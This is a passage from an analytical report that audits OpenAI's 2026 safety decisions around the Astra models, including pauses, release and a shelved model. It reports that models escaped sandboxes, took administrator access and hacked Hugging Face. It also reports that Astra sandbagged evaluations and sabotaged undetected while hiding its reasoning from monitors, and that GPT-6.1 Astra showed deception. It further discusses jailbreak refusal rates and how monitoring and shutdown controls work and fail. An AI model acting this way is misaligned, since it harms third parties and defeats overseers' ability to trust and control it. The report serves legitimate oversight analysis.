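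OpenAI had settled this wording before it tested Astra. The evidence could also have supported a rating below Critical, which OpenAI had given every earlier model. The company acted quickly, reaching its conclusion the night before the announcement after only a few days of results.

By 1 September OpenAI was convinced. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on an existing test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

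OpenAI deserves some credit for not arguing that a browser and an operating system are too few to count as "many" systems, as a company looking for an excuse could have done. But the finding had milder consequences for OpenAI than it might have, because the company could still release Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient. This fits Karnofsky's view that people at Anthropic would judge more candidly if a finding didn't force a long stop.

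The decision to restrict Astra on 7 August counts as caught. It protected the public before release, although OpenAI was already using the model internally. The company correctly stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reports that on 19 July another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, using material that other agents had left behind.

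### What the pauses stopped

"OpenAI paused training" could mean several things, most of them narrower than the phrase suggests. The first four rows of the table come from OpenAI's posts in August and September, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| When | What stopped | What continued or soon resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July incident | Research runs in which the newest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | A more limited and secure way of running code, restored fairly quickly |
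| From 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that did, including further tests |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training, under stricter controls, once the two weeks were over |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
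| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Use of models already released |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures as slowing Astra's development, which is more accurate than calling them a halt. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause but not its dates, so outsiders couldn't check what happened during it.

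Still, OpenAI could have looked careful with less demanding measures. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It restarted a large run two days later and announced this on 1 September. It said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but it didn't publish the pass mark or say who approved the restart. An industrial board that kept a project waiting for weeks would normally record why it changed its mind. Without such a record, we can't judge the decision to restart.

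### Releasing Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Two days before the release, it announced that the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first.

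In OpenAI's published tests, testers requested forbidden help with hacking, using tricks known to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI relies on classifiers, monitoring and action against suspicious accounts to stop the rest.

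Another test copied the conditions that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Researchers gave the models very hard tasks from ExploitGym and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 independent tests, or 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI had also focused on this kind of behaviour since the incident, so Astra may do better in a copy of the July conditions than in a new situation.

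At release, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to avoid the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that it had found this mostly by instructing the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall.

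The finding weakens some of the other evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If those flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra revealed less. Astra's ability to hide poor effort would also cast doubt on a future rule-out, because the developer would have to trust a low score. The Critical rating isn't affected, since a model can't raise its score by trying less hard.

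We cannot determine whether the release was right. OpenAI had defined the danger but had only a general standard for the safeguards, which had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders decided whether the safeguards met that standard. The company deserves credit for publishing the bad result about monitoring, since few outsiders could have discovered it.

### A second escape and a shelved model

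On 20 September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives these dates.

In August, OpenAI described new controls meant to stop a model from getting onto the internet by breaking into just one system. Yet a research model got online 23 days after the large run restarted. This shows that OpenAI's isolation was still too weak, but it doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, because it isn't clear whether the model belonged to that run.

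The decision to pause counts as caught, although the model had already got out. In June, OpenAI's staff had let one evaluation continue after a security alert, but this time the company stopped a wide range of work over limited access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) then reported on 23 October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models go online during training. OpenAI's post from the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, described using its strongest models to attack its own barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is much better for a company to find such weaknesses itself, but each one is also a reason to doubt that it has found them all.

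While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had been due for release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, confirmed this. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

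This counts as caught, and it is the best evidence in the sequence that an OpenAI gate can stop something. A test result led OpenAI to hold back a model before any customer had used it, although the company had planned to sell it within weeks. Neither Statoil nor BHP had held back a project that still looked profitable.

The case is less impressive for two reasons. First, OpenAI still had a new flagship product, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. It also went on to release other models in the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which its *Safety* news page listed by early November. Second, a model that deceives its users and departs from its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so commercial and safety concerns favored much the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers would love and that fails only on safety.

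OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). This decision is not determinable because the company may have fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1, trained a different model, or changed the tests, and the release is compatible with all three.

The first two possibilities need care because, as with the repeated tests at Macondo, each new attempt is another chance for a false pass. If the alignment tests wrongly pass a badly behaved model 20% of the time, a developer that tests up to three such models and releases the first to pass has a 49% chance of releasing one. The gatekeeper for GPT-6.2 should therefore have seen the failed results for GPT-6.1 along with the new ones, and an explanation of what had changed in between.

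### Moving the gates earlier

OpenAI's main gate used to be at release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much earlier gate, saying that structured safety documents "should be required" before any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally, these would be full safety cases covering technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misbehaviour.

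OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The wording "should be required" is also weaker than "is required", and the September text was a set of early guidelines.

OpenAI took a firmer position in its November post, which divided a model's progress into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release, with a required review before each transition. OpenAI had already introduced part of this process with Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The new process looks much more like an industrial stage gate than the 2025 framework did.

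The reviews differ in what they can know and what they can prevent:

| Review | Best evidence available | Main cost of stopping | Who is at risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training continues | Results from smaller runs and earlier versions, and tests of the isolation | Idle computers and delayed research | Anyone whose systems the model could reach by escaping |
| Before staff use the model | Tests of the trained model | Staff lose a tool that speeds up their work | The company's own systems, and outsiders if the model escapes |
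| Before release | All of the above, and experience from staff use | Lost sales and ground lost to rivals | Customers and the public |

Stopping a project is easier at an earlier gate, but less information is available then, as with RAND's early cost estimates for pioneer plants. Nobody can measure the finished model's capabilities before a training run, so a training gate can't depend mainly on ruling out dangerous capabilities. It has to depend on whether the isolation and monitoring would hold if the model turned out to be more capable than expected, which engineers can test in advance.

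In July, it would have helped to ask in advance which monitors covered the ExploitGym tests, because a reviewer would have learned that the monitor that read the models' reasoning did not cover them. This would have required a list of checks and someone with the authority to delay the test until the list was complete, but no forecast of the models' abilities.

Training also needs protection between reviews, because a model can change a lot during a run. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November post, OpenAI's system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. For other serious alerts, staff have up to 30 minutes to decide, about 50 times as long as the shutdown itself. Half an hour is a reasonable limit, given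 that hundreds of agents took up one of the July methods within hours, but a faster shutdown won't help much unless staff also decide faster.

Adding gates won't necessarily catch more problems. OpenAI's monitoring of released models resembles its internal monitoring, and both check the models' written reasoning. A model that learned to hide its intentions in that reasoning might therefore pass both the review before staff use and the review before release. Astra's test results make this a realistic worry. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs checks that don't depend on written reasoning, and at least one of the three reviews should use them.

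### Seven answers for four decisions

The table answers the audit questions for the decisions with the most public evidence.

| | Continuing the tests, June and July | Restricting Astra, 7 August | Releasing Astra, 3 September | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed first? | No clear rule for stopping | Yes | For the danger, but only loosely for the safeguards | OpenAI had standards, but when it set them is unclear |
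| Could the evidence go either way? | Yes, and the warnings were bad | Yes, earlier models rated lower | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same tests | Yes, the model failed |
| Already committed? | Tests under way | Internal work on Astra | A launch that OpenAI had already delayed | A planned October launch |
| Who could say no? | Staff on call in June, leaders handling the incident in July | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders, or the board's safety committee | Not clear who decided |
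| Before exposure? | No | Before the public, but after internal use began | Yes | Yes |
| Did it change anything? | No | Yes | Yes, it limited access and added monitoring | Yes |
| Revisited? | After the attack | Yes, on 1 September | Not clear | A later version came out in November |
| Verdict | Missed | Caught | Not determinable | Caught |

The row on who could say no is the weakest. OpenAI's framework sets out who approves safeguards, but before the attack, the warnings went to people handling individual incidents. On 27 June, the staff on call had to judge a single security alert. In July, the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

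### Did OpenAI learn, or did incidents force it?

One reading is that OpenAI's safety system improved after the attack. The company had ignored or misread its warnings beforehand, but then it published an embarrassing account, devoted a lot of computing power to monitoring, and rewrote its rules on stopping. It held Astra back when tests indicated the model was dangerous, and shelved a launch when GPT-6.1 Astra failed. It also brought in outside assessors, and its leaders proposed limits that all developers would share. However, it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that might discourage others from speaking up.

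The numbers offer some support for this. Before OpenAI knew about the break-in, staff had three clear signs of trouble (in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July), and none led to a lasting stop. Afterwards there were three more (on 7 August, on 20 September and with GPT-6.1 Astra), and OpenAI held something back each time. If the three stops had been distributed at random among the six warnings, the chance of all three falling on the last three warnings would have been 1 in 20. But outsiders are more likely to hear about a company's stops than about warnings it ignores, so OpenAI's record since July may be worse than it looks.

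On the other reading, the gates did little until accidents forced OpenAI to act. In July the company had a published framework, a safety group and a board committee, and none of them prevented the attack. METR had publicly described the gap in January 2025. OpenAI extended its monitoring after one escape and took training offline after what Campbell calls a series of incidents. It was also under outside pressure by late August, when Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had told it to preserve documents. Even the restrictions on Astra came only 17 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, when ignoring a test of hacking ability would have looked terrible.

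The second reading better explains why the rules changed when they did, but it doesn't explain everything that happened under the new rules. A test was enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't attacked anyone as far as the public knows. Most likely, an accident made OpenAI build gates it should already have had, and at least one of them then worked.

Learning from accidents means that someone is harmed first. Here that included Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This approach also works only if people can recover from the first serious failure. Developers can learn from other companies' accidents instead of waiting for their own. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and any company training similar models could have checked its own coverage that month.

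OpenAI could also cut its new checks back later, as IPA has seen companies do with reviews they added after a failure. The monitoring is an obvious candidate for cuts because it uses so much computing power and will mostly find nothing if the models behave. A board member could ask each quarter what share of training and testing the monitors covered, how many serious alerts came in, and how many led to a pause within 30 minutes. If coverage falls during a quiet period, the gates are probably weakening, even if every model still passes.
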